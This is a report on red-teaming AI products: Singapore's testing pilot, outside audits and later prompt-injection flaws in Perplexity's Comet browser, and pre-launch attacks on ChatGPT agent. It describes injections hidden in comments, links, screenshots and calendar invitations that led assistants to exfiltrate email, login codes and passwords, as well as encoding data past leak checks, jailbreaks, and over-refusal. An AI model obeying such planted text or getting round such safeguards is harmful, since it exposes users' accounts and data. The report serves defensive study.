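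Guardrails AI simulated ordinary and unusual customers instead of attackers. It ran about 100 conversations on each topic and looked for invented facts, toxic language and over-refusal, which means declining a legitimate question that the chatbot has the information to answer. Red teamers can easily overlook over-refusal, because a chatbot that refused everything would do perfectly on PRISM Eval's scale, even though it would be useless to a traveller asking whether he can pack a kitchen knife. The team changed its priorities partway through, after seeing the same patterns recur in the conversations.

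The PRISM Eval tests took about 50 hours of the airport staff's time and about 50 of the firm's. The chatbot's developer spent roughly another week building a connection between the two systems. PRISM Eval then upgraded its platform midway through the pilot, which broke the scripts, and the team had to adjust them before finishing.

### The hospital's summaries

Changi General Hospital had an application that read reports of colonoscopies and tissue samples. It extracted eight key facts, such as the number and size of a patient's polyps, and recommended follow-up according to American guidelines. The hospital hoped eventually to use it at scale without a person checking every case.

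It already scored the summaries automatically with a popular open-source tool, but doubted that the scores matched experts' judgement. Standard scores of this kind may give every claim in a report equal weight, so a summary could score well while getting the number of polyps wrong, which might make it useless to a doctor.

The testing firm SoftServe evaluated the application's fact extraction and its recommendations separately, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025). The firm compared both with correct answers that the hospital and its experts had prepared for about 100 anonymised reports. It also wrote the guidelines as a computer program, fed in the facts the application had extracted, and checked whether the application's recommendation followed from them.

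Sometimes the recommendation was right although the facts were wrong. This can happen when several findings each lead to the same advice. If one large polyp is enough to bring a patient back early, miscounting the small ones makes no difference. But for a patient whose follow-up depends on the count, the same mistake could mean returning years too late.

SoftServe also found unusual cases not covered by the rules of the program that checked the application. The participants thought that 100 reports could not capture the variety of real ones.

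The exercise tested this application for failures that a patient might encounter by chance. Those were the failures the hospital had most reason to fear. Nobody attacked the application, so this was not red teaming in the security sense. The exercise took about 30 hours.

### The manufacturer's knowledge bot

A large manufacturer, which the foundation does not name, had a chatbot that answered employees' product questions in English and Chinese. The answers came from internal documents, some of them valuable to competitors. The testing firm Vulcan tried to make the chatbot reveal its system prompt and confidential business information, and to produce harmful content.

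Vulcan generated more than 1,600 test cases, half in English and half in Chinese. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Multilingual Internal Knowledge Bot* (2025), attacks in Chinese succeeded nearly twice as often as attacks in English. In one example, the bot refused an English request for sales commission rates but complied when the testers repeated it in Chinese. The builder had further trained the model to speak good Chinese, but its safeguards had not improved to match. Microsoft's red team had found the opposite with Phi-3.5, so a builder should test each language its users speak.

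The participants also didn't disclose the percentages behind "nearly twice." A rise from 2% to 4% would call for some repairs, but a rise from 30% to 60% would be a reason to switch the bot off.

Retrieval made the bot's answers more accurate but also gave it more information it could leak. Vulcan advised masking the most confidential information before the application indexes it, and checking whether each employee may see a document before the bot uses it. This is least privilege again, and it protects the document even when the bot fails to refuse a request.

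The tests also shut down part of the service. Vulcan's traffic set off the manufacturer's defence against attackers who flood a system with requests, because nobody had thought to exempt the testers. The shutdown did no harm and showed that the defence worked, but on a live service it could have cut off real users.

### What builders underestimated

The most common problem was finding suitable test data, which participants struggled with in 13 of the 17 cases. Even a company with years of records may lack suitable data, because the records may contain private information and seldom include correct answers. The hospital had old reports but still needed experts to annotate them. There may be no records at all of unusual or hostile questions. Public test sets were often of little help. AI Verify Foundation's *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025), which covers the testing of a health chatbot, reports that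 participants found fixed test sets inadequate for a real application.

Someone also had to define a good answer. Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm Aiquris called running tests and computing numbers "the easy part", and thought it was harder to know which tests to run and how to interpret the results. Even a standard measure such as "faithfulness" can have more than one definition. Under one, the source document must support the answer, while under another, the answer only has to avoid contradicting the document. A chatbot that adds a plausible detail the document never mentions fails the first test and passes the second.

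AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025) describes a grey zone between acceptable and unacceptable answers from a Malaysian customer-service chatbot, where the boundary depended on culture and legal precedent. AIDX, the testing firm, didn't have enough local knowledge, so the builder supplied examples from which it could create attacks. This made the tests more relevant, but they also started from problems the builder had already thought of.

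Builders generally accepted that they should involve doctors, lawyers or product specialists early, but underestimated how much work these experts would have to do. An expert may have to choose which risks to test, label the data, check the automated grading and interpret the results. Participants listed access to experts as a difficulty in only four cases, perhaps because the tests were small. At the hospital, the experts were too busy to keep labelling new cases each time the team improved the application.

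### When a model grades the answers

Reading 27,000 chatbot replies carefully is impractical for people, so testers of 13 or 14 of the applications (the foundation's table and text give different numbers) had a language model grade at least some of the output. The testers give the grading model a reply, usually with the question that led to it, and instructions for deciding whether the reply is acceptable. They may add a correct answer or some examples. The model returns a score or a verdict.

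Using a model as the grader works better than matching words for judging whether a reply is polite or a summary is complete. But the verdict depends heavily on how the testers word the instructions, and it can be hard to find out why the model reached it. In an essay for the pilot report, Leigh Bates of PwC, which sells testing tools of this kind, warns that a grader may be biased when it comes from the same family as the model under test. PwC had not seen this happen in its own assessments. Bates also warns against relying on model graders simply because they are convenient.

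The usual remedy is calibration. Experts grade a sample of replies, and the testers compare those grades with the model's and revise the model's instructions until the two mostly agree. At Changi Airport this took three or four rounds. Guardrails AI used a separate grader for each type of failure. The one for invented facts split each reply into claims and checked each against the airport's documents. People then reviewed a sample of the results from every topic.

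Even a well-calibrated grader can give a misleading total when failures are rare. Suppose that 27 of 27,000 replies are harmful, and that the grader catches all of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag about 297 replies, and roughly nine in ten will be harmless. The grader is still useful, because people can read 297 replies, but its raw count is about 11 times the true number of harmful replies.

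Missed failures are harder to deal with. If the grader overlooks ten of the 27, a reviewer who rereads 200 of the replies it passed has about a 7% chance of finding one. Testers are more likely to detect the problem if they give the grader replies they already know are harmful and count how many it misses.

The grader also needs the right definition of failure. Vulcan's grader marked a reply as a failure if it went along with the attacker's aim. A chatbot that invents commission rates fails by that definition, but it hasn't leaked anything. Someone has to compare the reply with the real figures to tell an invention from a leak.

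The hospital's case shows that a model is sometimes unnecessary. Once SoftServe had the facts in a fixed format, a short program could compare them with the experts' answers. Such a program is cheap to run and gives the same result every time, so it is a better choice than a model wherever the correct answer is definite.

### Confidential results

IMDA and the foundation wanted to learn how builders chose which risks to test for and how testers designed the tests. They did not ask to see the results, which stayed with the companies. Confidentiality may well have made it easier for banks and hospitals to take part. But it means that the pilot shows how people tested 17 applications, not how often those applications failed or how many of them their builders repaired.

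The case studies include some findings, such as the gap between English and Chinese, but the participants decided what to disclose. Testing firms hoping for customers had a reason to show that their methods produce interesting findings, and builders had a reason to keep the worst findings private. The accounts of practical problems are probably more reliable, since neither side gains much by reporting that a test broke its own scripts or knocked out a client's service.

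### The Sandbox and the Starter Kit

In July 2025, IMDA and the foundation turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Engagements last up to three months, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The rules in AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) are much like the pilot's. An application may be live or heading for launch, the results remain confidential, and the programme does not certify the product. The organisers were working towards paying part of the testers' fees. They also wanted applications that would teach them something new, such as agents.

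By May 2026 the programme had supported tests of 30 applications, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That total appears to include the pilot, because the foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists 17 case studies from 2025 and 13 from 2026. The 2026 case studies include a hiring agent, an accounting application that uses agents, and a chatbot that offers children emotional support. Changi General Hospital returned with a different application, a chatbot that junior doctors can ask about treatment and doses.

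One of the 2026 cases gives more detail than most of the pilot's. Vulcan tested Jingjai, an assistant that answers questions about insurance and benefits for employees of KBTG, the technology arm of a Thai bank. AI Verify Foundation's *Jingjai* reports 1,276 test cases, made by combining 11 threats with 29 attack techniques in four forms of language: Thai, English, a mix of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters. Vulcan also ran identical attacks in separate sessions.

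Attacks in Thai succeeded slightly more often than attacks in English, though Vulcan cautions that the sample was small. Attacks in Romanised Thai succeeded less often, but the testers found that the assistant often hadn't understood the question. Any protection this gives will disappear when the builder upgrades to a better model. It was already unreliable in testing, where the assistant once began to describe its internal workings in reply to a request in Romanised Thai.

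Jingjai was also supposed to give facts and no advice, but in Thai it named shares to buy. It handled notorious political subjects well, such as the law against insulting the monarchy, but showed bias against people from rural Thailand. A builder listing forbidden subjects may be more likely to think of the monarchy than of prejudice against rural applicants.

The Starter Kit, IMDA's voluntary testing guide, draws on the pilot and is meant mainly for testing completed applications and their safeguards before public launch. The May 2025 consultation draft covered four risks: invented or inaccurate answers, undesirable content, data leaks and hostile prompts. Version 1.0, published in January 2026 after comments from more than 60 companies, added bias in decisions. IMDA advises builders to choose the relevant risks and set a passing mark before running the tests, then decide whether the application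 is good enough. It sets no universal passing mark because a medical application needs a higher standard than a general enquiry service.

That is sensible, but it doesn't solve the airport's problem, since each builder still has to decide for itself how much resistance is enough. It also makes the order of the steps important, because a company that chooses its passing mark after seeing its score will be tempted to choose one it has already reached.

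The kit recommends testing the application's components as well as its outputs, "particularly when output results are not up to expectations". The hospital's experience suggests that testing components only after seeing bad outputs is too late for high-stakes uses, since a team that waited for bad recommendations would not have looked at the facts behind the correct ones. The kit's mistaken figure of 10,000 prompts for catching a rare failure also seems to come from the pilot, since it appears in an essay that a co-founder of Guardrails AI wrote for the pilot report.

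Participants in the pilot had asked for common standards, so that two firms testing the same system would get the same result, and for a way to identify competent testers. The pilot provides little evidence of how closely two firms' results would agree, because AskMax's two testers looked mostly for different things. In April 2026, Singapore proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026).

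AI Verify Foundation has since accredited a first group of testing firms under its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*. A firm must show technical skill, sound finances and the capacity to do the work, and must renew its accreditation after 12 months. The foundation warns that accreditation does not guarantee the safety of anything the firm tests, and that an assessment does not cover later changes to the application. A builder who later replaces the model, as Fox did in her sample shop, needs a new test.

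## The Comet browser: an outside audit before launch and the flaws found after it, 2025 to 2026

The AI search company Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to attack its Comet browser before launch. Trail of Bits eventually published its findings, and several other firms have published the flaws they found in the released product. Outsiders can therefore compare what the testers found with what went wrong later, which they could not do for Singapore's pilot because the companies kept the results private.

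Comet is a web browser with an assistant in a sidebar. The assistant can read the page the user has open, search the browsing history and operate the browser much as a person would, which makes it an agent. Most people stay signed in to email and other accounts in their browser, so an assistant that can open any page can also open those accounts.

### The audit of April 2025

According to Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, the auditors began by mapping where data sits and how it moves. They divided the product into two main trust zones, areas that each need protection from faults in the other. One was the user's machine, which holds browsing data and cookies, the small files that keep a user signed in to websites. The other was Perplexity's servers, which host the chat and agent sessions.

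The assistant's tools carry data between the user's machine and the servers. When a user asks for a summary of a web page, the page's text goes to the servers for the model to read. If the model then uses a tool to open another page, the browser loads it with the user's cookies, and the website treats the visit as the user's own. That page's contents can then go to the servers too. So a stranger who writes the first page may be able to influence what the browser fetches from the user's accounts without breaking into the machine or the servers.

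The auditors found four kinds of indirect injection that exploited this: fake instructions for summarising a page, fake security checks, fake system instructions, and fake user messages. They built five working attacks from these, some combining two kinds. In every attack, the user only asked for a summary of a page the attacker controlled, and the assistant sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server.

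One of the five contained accidental spelling mistakes by the auditors. When they corrected the spelling, the assistant recognised the text as fraudulent and ignored it. If they had tested only the corrected version, they would have concluded that Comet could resist that attack.

The five attacks show that a stranger could steal email, but Trail of Bits does not report how often they succeeded. In its account, Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, says the work "helped us identify and close these gaps before launch". The account does not describe the repairs or report that the auditors tested them, so the only evidence it gives for the claim is Perplexity's own statement. Customers could not have evaluated that claim at launch, because Trail of Bits published its account seven months later, in February 2026.

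### Brave's finding

Perplexity released Comet on 9 July 2025 to subscribers on a $200-a-month plan and some people on a waiting list, according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. The company advertised "enterprise-grade security", a phrase that Tom's Hardware treated as a warning sign in *Perplexity's AI-powered Comet browser leaves users vulnerable to phishing scams*.

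On 25 July, 16 days after the launch, Brave reported a flaw to Perplexity. Brave makes a competing browser and was developing a similar assistant, so it stood to gain from bad publicity about Comet. But it published a demonstration of the flaw and a dated record of its dealings with Perplexity.

In the demonstration, a user opened a Reddit discussion and asked Comet for a summary. One comment contained hidden instructions. Following them, the assistant looked up the user's email address, read a one-time login code in the user's Gmail and posted both on Reddit, which let the attacker take over the user's Perplexity account. Chaikin and Sahib point out in *Agentic Browser Security* that browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data. That protection is useless here because the assistant visits both sites as the user.

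This closely resembled what the auditors had shown in April. The user made the same request, and the assistant again took private information from Gmail. The main difference was that Trail of Bits had used its own pages, whereas Brave used a comment on a site that the attacker did not control. This was worse because a cautious user can't avoid such an attack just by staying away from suspicious websites, since popular ones are full of strangers' comments.

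Chaikin and Sahib say this happened because Comet passed part of the page to the model without distinguishing it from the user's instructions. Comet's code is not public, so Brave inferred this from the assistant's behaviour. If Brave is right, Comet launched without even the partial defence of marking outside content as data.

Perplexity put in a fix within two days, but Brave found the next day that it was incomplete. By 13 August the attack no longer seemed to work, and Brave published its account a week later. Further tests then showed that Perplexity still had not fully dealt with this kind of attack, so Brave reported it again.

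Perplexity's head of communications said, "This vulnerability is fixed," and added that the company had worked with Brave to repair it, according to PPC Land. Perplexity may have meant only the demonstrated attack, while Brave's update was about that kind of attack in general. Polley's statement about the audit is ambiguous in the same way, since Perplexity could have blocked all five of the auditors' attacks before launch and still left Comet open to another.

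### Links, screenshots and calendar invitations

Over the next few months, other researchers got instructions to the assistant by routes that did not depend on a page summary.

The security firm LayerX attacked Comet through a link. Comet accepted questions for the assistant as part of a web address, so an attacker could put instructions in the address and didn't need a malicious page. When a user clicked the link, the assistant collected email and calendar information and sent it to the attacker. Perplexity had a check to stop sensitive data from leaving, but LayerX got past it by having the assistant encode the data first. LayerX reported the flaw on 27 August. Perplexity replied that it could see no security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable".

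Perplexity's first reply is hard to defend if the demonstration worked as LayerX describes. Valasys Media, a marketing company's site, reports that Perplexity later said it had identified the issue independently and patched it. This may be true, since the person who answers a bug report doesn't always know what the engineers are doing, but it would mean the first reply was wrong about the impact. In October, Perplexity also raised its classification of a flaw found by ActiveFence, another security firm, according to the firm's *Perplexing* (2025). ActiveFence had used hidden instructions to make Comet show phishing links.

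On 1 October, Brave reported a second flaw, this time in how Comet handled screenshots. Comet let users capture part of a page and ask about the image. The model could pick up text too faint for a person to notice and treat it as instructions. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib found a related problem in Fellou, another company's browser, and called indirect prompt injection a systemic challenge for AI browsers. Perplexity made Comet free for everyone the day after Brave reported the screenshot flaw.

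Three weeks later, in October, Perplexity's security team wrote that malicious prompt injection "remains an unsolved problem across the industry", in a post that PPC Land quotes. This was more candid than the earlier replies, but Perplexity could have told its first customers the same thing in July. In November, Perplexity gave the assistant a visible record of its actions and added safeguards for logins and purchases, according to ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*.

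The most serious of the later reports came from Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. Its researchers sent a calendar invitation with instructions for the assistant hidden in the description. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, the assistant searched the files on the user's computer, opened one containing passwords and sent its contents to the researchers' website. Zenity (2026) also describes a version of the attack that went through the user's password manager and could take over the whole account.

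This repair took much longer than the one for the flaw Brave reported. According to Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, the researchers reported the file theft on 22 October 2025 and Perplexity issued a fix 93 days later. Perplexity changed the browser's code so that the user could still open local files but the assistant could not, regardless of the model's output. Within four days, Zenity found that the assistant could still reach the files through a form of address the new rule did not cover. Perplexity blocked that too, and Zenity confirmed the repair on 13 February 2026.

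This was a better kind of fix than the earlier ones, even though the first attempt failed. The gap was an ordinary programming mistake, which an engineer could find and correct without predicting how a model would respond to new wording. The rule stops a hijacked assistant from reading the user's files, though it does not stop a stranger from hijacking the assistant.

### A report that Perplexity called fake

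In November 2025, the browser security firm SquareX claimed that a little-documented interface in Comet could let an attacker run commands on the user's computer. Two built-in extensions, which users could not switch off, used the interface. In a demonstration, SquareX replaced one of them with a malicious copy and launched ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays.

Perplexity dismissed this as "fake security research", according to SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability*. It said the demonstration needed a person to install malware by hand. It also said that it could not open SquareX's report and got no answer when it asked for access. It still changed Comet as a precaution. TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims* reports SquareX's reply that other attack routes would need less help from the user,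 and that outside researchers had reproduced the attack.

Perplexity is right that a user who can be persuaded to install malware is at risk in any browser, but the interface still mattered if, as SquareX said, it let a compromised extension control the whole computer. SquareX conceded that, without the user's help, an attacker would need something like access to Perplexity's own systems or a second flaw, which makes the risk remote. The attack did not involve prompt injection, so it is little evidence of whether Perplexity had fixed what the auditors found.

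### Perplexity's detectors

Perplexity also built a detector, BrowseSafe, to screen web pages for injected instructions before the assistant acts on them. The company reported that BrowseSafe caught 91% of attacks, compared with 85% for GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes*. At that rate, it would miss 90 of every 1,000 malicious pages. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that even a very low failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to email and banking.

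In October 2026, Perplexity staff and university researchers published a much larger study, *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They started with pages that a working browser agent had read over the previous year. After removing duplicates, they had three models vote on whether each of about 1.1 million suspicious pages contained an instruction meant to divert an agent from its task. About 58,000 did. So the threat was real by then, though the count doesn't show how many of these instructions worked or did any harm.

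The new detectors did better than the first. The published figures imply that the text version caught about 98% of attacks when it read a page's underlying code, and 92% to 94% when it read simplified versions of the page. It wrongly flagged between 1% and 7% of harmless pages, depending on the version. Someone who has an assistant read 100 pages a day might see several false alarms a day, and users who see many false alarms tend to ignore them.

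Models also followed hidden instructions that they could recognise as attacks. The researchers gave 15 models the same pages twice, once to classify and once while carrying out a user's task. In about three-quarters of the cases where a model followed the hidden instructions during the task, it identified them as an attack in the classification test.

The researchers then tried adapting the attacks, running 1,024 tasks against each of seven models. The instructions they had collected from websites worked against GPT-5.5 on only five tasks when used word for word. When software could revise the instructions after each failure, for up to 64 attempts, the attack succeeded on 668 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest failure rate against the revised attacks, at 31%, up from 2% with the original wording. The other five models failed on between 79% and 95% of tasks.

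Chen and colleagues tested models in a sandbox, so their results are not a measure of how often Comet fails. But real attackers can test their attacks in much the same way. Zenity's researchers tried the invitation on their own accounts, rewriting it until it worked reliably, and then needed only one attempt on the intended victim.

### Why the flaws kept coming

Incomplete repairs are the best-documented explanation. Brave found that Perplexity's first fix was inadequate and that a later one still left openings, and Zenity got around the first version of the file rule. But these repairs were for flaws reported after the launch. Nobody outside Perplexity has published a test of the repairs made after the audit, so it's unclear whether they were incomplete too. They were probably at least narrow, because soon after launch Brave found a flaw similar to those the auditors had found.

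Brave's attack needed only an assistant that could summarise a page and operate the browser. Trail of Bits had attacked both abilities in April, so features added after the audit cannot explain Brave's finding. They might explain the screenshot or link attacks, but neither Perplexity nor the auditors have said publicly which features existed at the time of the audit.

The limits of the audit more plausibly explain the later reports. All five attacks published from the audit began with a page summary and ended in Gmail, and none used a calendar invitation, a screenshot or local files. The auditors may have tried other routes without success, or had no time for them. Trail of Bits does not say how long the engagement lasted or list what it covered. Brave's first finding, at least, was within the area the audit covered.

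Each repair seems to have blocked a particular attack without fixing the weakness David C described, which is that the model could not reliably separate instructions from data. This would explain most of the record, including why the April and July findings were similar and why researchers easily found new ways to attack. It also fits the tests by Perplexity's own staff, in which models that withstood nearly every known attack failed once the attacks could be reworded.

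Other companies' products failed in the same way, which Perplexity's repairs and the limits of one audit can't explain. In June 2026, LayerX got six AI tools to reveal sensitive data by presenting the request as part of a game. Most of the vendors had not fixed the problem when Horne (2026) reported it in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*. The browsers tested included Comet and OpenAI's Atlas, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*.

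Perplexity's description of prompt injection as an unsolved problem is fair, but it only partly excuses the company. Its block on local file access shows that a builder can limit the damage without solving the problem. By April 2025, the auditors had shown Perplexity that a stranger's web page could direct the assistant into a user's private accounts. The company could have blocked access to local files then, when few customers would have missed it, instead of waiting until January 2026. Email is harder to restrict, because reading and writing messages is part of what Perplexity is selling. Brave suggested asking the user before every sensitive action and keeping the assistant's stronger powers out of ordinary browsing, since an assistant doesn't need access to the user's email to summarise a Reddit discussion.

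## ChatGPT agent: tests by security firms and two governments, May to September 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent to paying subscribers on 17 July 2025, eight days after Perplexity released Comet. The agent had similar powers to Comet and could operate websites, run code and read a user's email. Several outside groups, including a British government institute, had attacked it in tests before the launch, and an American government institute continued to do so afterwards. OpenAI has published much more about these tests than Perplexity has about its audit, but it gives the least detail about hidden instructions, which are the main danger to an ordinary user.

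ChatGPT agent combined two earlier products: Operator, which clicked and typed on websites for the user, and deep research, which read many sources and wrote a report. It could also run code in a terminal and read from services such as Gmail through connectors. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), a user could ask it to plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients. If a site needed a password, the user took over the agent's browser, logged in and handed control back.

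The agent worked on a remote virtual computer, so a hijacked agent could not simply open files on the user's own machine, as a hijacked Comet could. The user's online accounts were still exposed, because the agent's browser could stay logged in between tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page, gives the example of an agent that reads a malicious comment while looking for a restaurant and sends a stranger a password reset code from the user's Gmail. Brave got Comet to do almost the same thing. OpenAI was more candid than Perplexity at launch, telling customers that the agent's new tools and wider audience raised its overall risk.

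### Who attacked what

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company's published report on the product's testing and safeguards, covers two kinds of human red teaming. Several cybersecurity organisations tried prompt injection, while OpenAI's own testers looked for injections that could extract private data. Other testers tried to get help with making a biological weapon. They included 16 people with PhDs relevant to biosafety, the research organisation FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also had early access.

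The 16 biosafety specialists, FAR.AI and the UK institute ran separate tests. FAR.AI spent 40 hours on its test, and the UK institute found seven universal jailbreaks, which work across many different forbidden requests. Some press reports mix these tests up. VentureBeat, for example, describes 16 researchers who had 40 hours and found seven universal exploits.

OpenAI doesn't name the security firms or report how long they spent, how many attacks they tried or how many worked. It withholds details of attacks and fixes to avoid guiding attackers. That is a good reason to keep the attacks secret, but attackers would learn very little from how many hours the firms spent testing.

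### The injection scores

OpenAI does publish scores for the model's own resistance to hidden instructions. It compares the agent with two versions of Operator, one running on GPT-4o and one on o3.

| Test | ChatGPT agent resisted | Operator (o3) | Operator (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions or data theft, text browser, synthetic pages | 99.5% | not given | not given |
| Irrelevant instructions, visual browser, cases drawn from red teaming | 95% | 89% | 82% |
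| Theft of data already in the conversation, visual browser | 78% | 80% | 75% |
| Theft of data the agent must first fetch, visual browser | 67% | 75% | 58% |

The text browser gives the model the words of a page, while the visual browser shows it the page as a person would see it. The last two tests concern data exfiltration. In the first, the agent already has the private data, perhaps because the user asked for a summary of the night's email, and a web page contains an instruction to pass the data on. In the second, the agent has to retrieve the data first, as Comet did when it looked up a login code in Gmail.

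Averaging these figures would be wrong because the tasks are so different. The agent failed on 0.5% of the synthetic cases and 5% of those drawn from red teaming. Human testers may well have found harder cases than software wrote, but the two tests also used different browsers, so it's unclear from the scores how much of the gap is due to the testers.

The lowest score is the most surprising. Attacks that tried to make the agent fetch data and then send it succeeded more often than attacks that only tried to make it send data, even though they need more steps. OpenAI doesn't explain this, but the fetch-and-send cases may have been more persuasive.

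The agent also did worse than the o3 version of Operator on both exfiltration tests. On the harder one, the agent failed 33% of cases and Operator failed 25%. OpenAI doesn't report the number of cases, and if there were 100 per product, a gap of that size could easily be chance. VentureBeat omits the o3 version and presents the scores of the GPT-4o version, a different product from the agent, as "before" and the agent's as "after", as if red teaming had produced the difference.

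OpenAI notes that these figures measure only the model, without the filters, confirmations and other limits around it. The share of such attacks that would have worked on customers could therefore be lower than the third implied by the 67% score, because a filter might have caught the page or the user might have noticed what the agent was doing. OpenAI has not published a score for the whole product, which is the figure a customer would want. A year later, in a different set of OpenAI tests, hidden instructions still succeeded against GPT-5.6 about 3% to 4% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

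### Two flaws that looked useless

CAISI is part of NIST, the US government's standards institute. It used its early access to learn how ChatGPT agent was built, then attacked the released product. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that the team found two new software flaws of a conventional kind. CAISI at first thought they were useless to an attacker because the product's other security measures seemed to block any use of them.

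After further analysis, the team got around those measures by combining the flaws with agent hijacking, NIST's term for an indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions. The full attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it would have let a skilled attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

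CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes the mistaken first judgement to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI attributes it to CAISI. The difference matters because a company has an obvious motive to dismiss a report about its own product, as Perplexity did when it told LayerX that a flaw in Comet had no security impact. CAISI had no product to defend, and its team included experts in both cybersecurity and agents, yet it made the same kind of mistake. Other testers have probably dismissed flaws in agents that are more serious than they look.

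Specialists in only one field could easily have missed this attack. A penetration tester might have found the two flaws but given them a low priority because other defences blocked them. A prompt injection tester might have hijacked the agent without realising how much an attacker could do with it. A builder told of an "unexploitable" flaw in an agent should therefore fix it anyway or ask someone who knows about hijacking to look again. The CAISI team also used ChatGPT agent itself to help find the flaws.

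OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, far faster than Perplexity had dealt with the theft of local files. OpenAI doesn't describe the fix, but correcting the software flaws would have stopped the attack, because it needed all of its parts to work.

The quick fix came after the launch, so customers had already used the product with the flaws in it. OpenAI doesn't report when CAISI found the flaws, whether anyone else had found them, or how many attempts the 50% figure is based on. The US government's statement, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), confirms that the work led to security improvements but refers readers to the companies for details, as does the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI is therefore the only public source for most of what the two governments found in its product.

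Aurascape (2025), a security vendor, also reported a flaw in the agent on 4 August. Aurascape says OpenAI confirmed the flaw the same day and patched it within two weeks.

### The biology tests

The biology tests concerned danger from users rather than from web pages. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it classed the product as high-risk as a precaution (Fortune, 2025). Under the company's own rules, that classification required stronger safeguards.

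OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier then picked out conversations about biology, and a second model read those and decided whether the user could see the reply. Automated systems and human reviewers looked for suspicious accounts to ban.

The 16 biosafety specialists attacked an early version of these safeguards through the product's web interface. They made 179 submissions and considered 110 of them unsafe. In 25 of the others, the agent had been too cautious about a harmless question. Sixteen of the 179 submissions exceeded OpenAI's risk threshold. OpenAI says that before launch it either patched each of these 16 or decided on review that the content was allowed, but it doesn't say how many it patched.

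The testers submitted only conversations they thought worth reporting, and OpenAI doesn't say how many other attempts failed, so 16 out of 179 is not an attack success rate. OpenAI turned some of the testers' prompts into a test set, on which the model alone gave a safe reply 88% of the time, compared with 97% on a set that resembled risky requests from real users.

In 40 hours of testing over two weeks, FAR.AI found three partial vulnerabilities, which got past some layers of defence but not all. It concluded that the agent seemed more resistant than other models it had tested in a comparable way, but warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and use of tools, which could be a single point of failure. FAR.AI also tested GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August, and got past all of its real-time safeguards, according to FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating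 Critical Research* (2025). OpenAI was able to deal with that before release. FAR.AI got past GPT-5's safeguards even though it thought they were stronger than o3's, so its failure to get through all of ChatGPT agent's defences in 40 hours is only modest reassurance.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, examined what the agent could do with its guardrails removed. The agent seemed to change during the tests. It stopped running long chains of searches and began to answer after a single step of about 15 seconds, and its scores on two sets of questions fell below o3's. Builders often change a product up to the launch, so testers may measure a version that no customer will use.

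### What the UK institute could see

The UK AI Security Institute began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May, starting with o3, which had an earlier set of defences. Over four rounds of attacks and repairs, it found seven universal jailbreaks, all of which also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven. When it published the system card on launch day, it still planned to send the institute the updated system for further testing.

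The work continued until the release of GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. Over the whole period the institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports covering both products. Some led OpenAI to change the product's code, some to change how it enforced its policies, and others to retrain the classifiers.

Several of the faults were in how OpenAI had configured the product, which let harmful content enter or leave by certain routes without triggering moderation. Testing the filter alone would not have revealed this, because that content never reached the filter. The institute found these faults by testing the product end to end, which OpenAI says was especially useful.

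The institute had advantages that a real attacker would not have. It could read OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse and the reasoning of the models that monitored conversations, so it could often learn why an attack had failed, while an outsider would see only a refusal. OpenAI also switched off its system for banning accounts, which let the testers continue after hundreds of failed attempts.

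The seven jailbreaks are therefore a poor guide to how quickly an ordinary attacker would succeed. Giving testers such access still makes sense, because the builder wants to find flaws before attackers do, and the institute had about ten weeks before the launch, whereas attackers can keep trying for as long as the product exists. The access also makes a lack of findings more informative, because a team that can read the monitor's reasoning has a better chance of finding a flaw than one that can't.

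By the end, according to OpenAI, the institute thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. Finding a universal jailbreak that evaded the whole system took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so OpenAI would probably notice and ban anyone developing one. OpenAI had tested its banning process on two days of its red teamers' traffic, and its staff banned every tester who had been active.

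In *ChatGPT Agent*, an independent review of the system card, AI Lab Watch is sceptical about bans because an attacker can open several accounts. OpenAI has measures against this but has not published a test of them. The flags appear while someone is developing the attack, so a person who gets a finished jailbreak from someone else may set off few of them. AI Lab Watch also points out that once OpenAI had fixed the reported flaws, outsiders could not tell how hard it would be to find new ones. The institute's red team has since broken the safeguards of a newer ChatGPT model and obtained hacking tips in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

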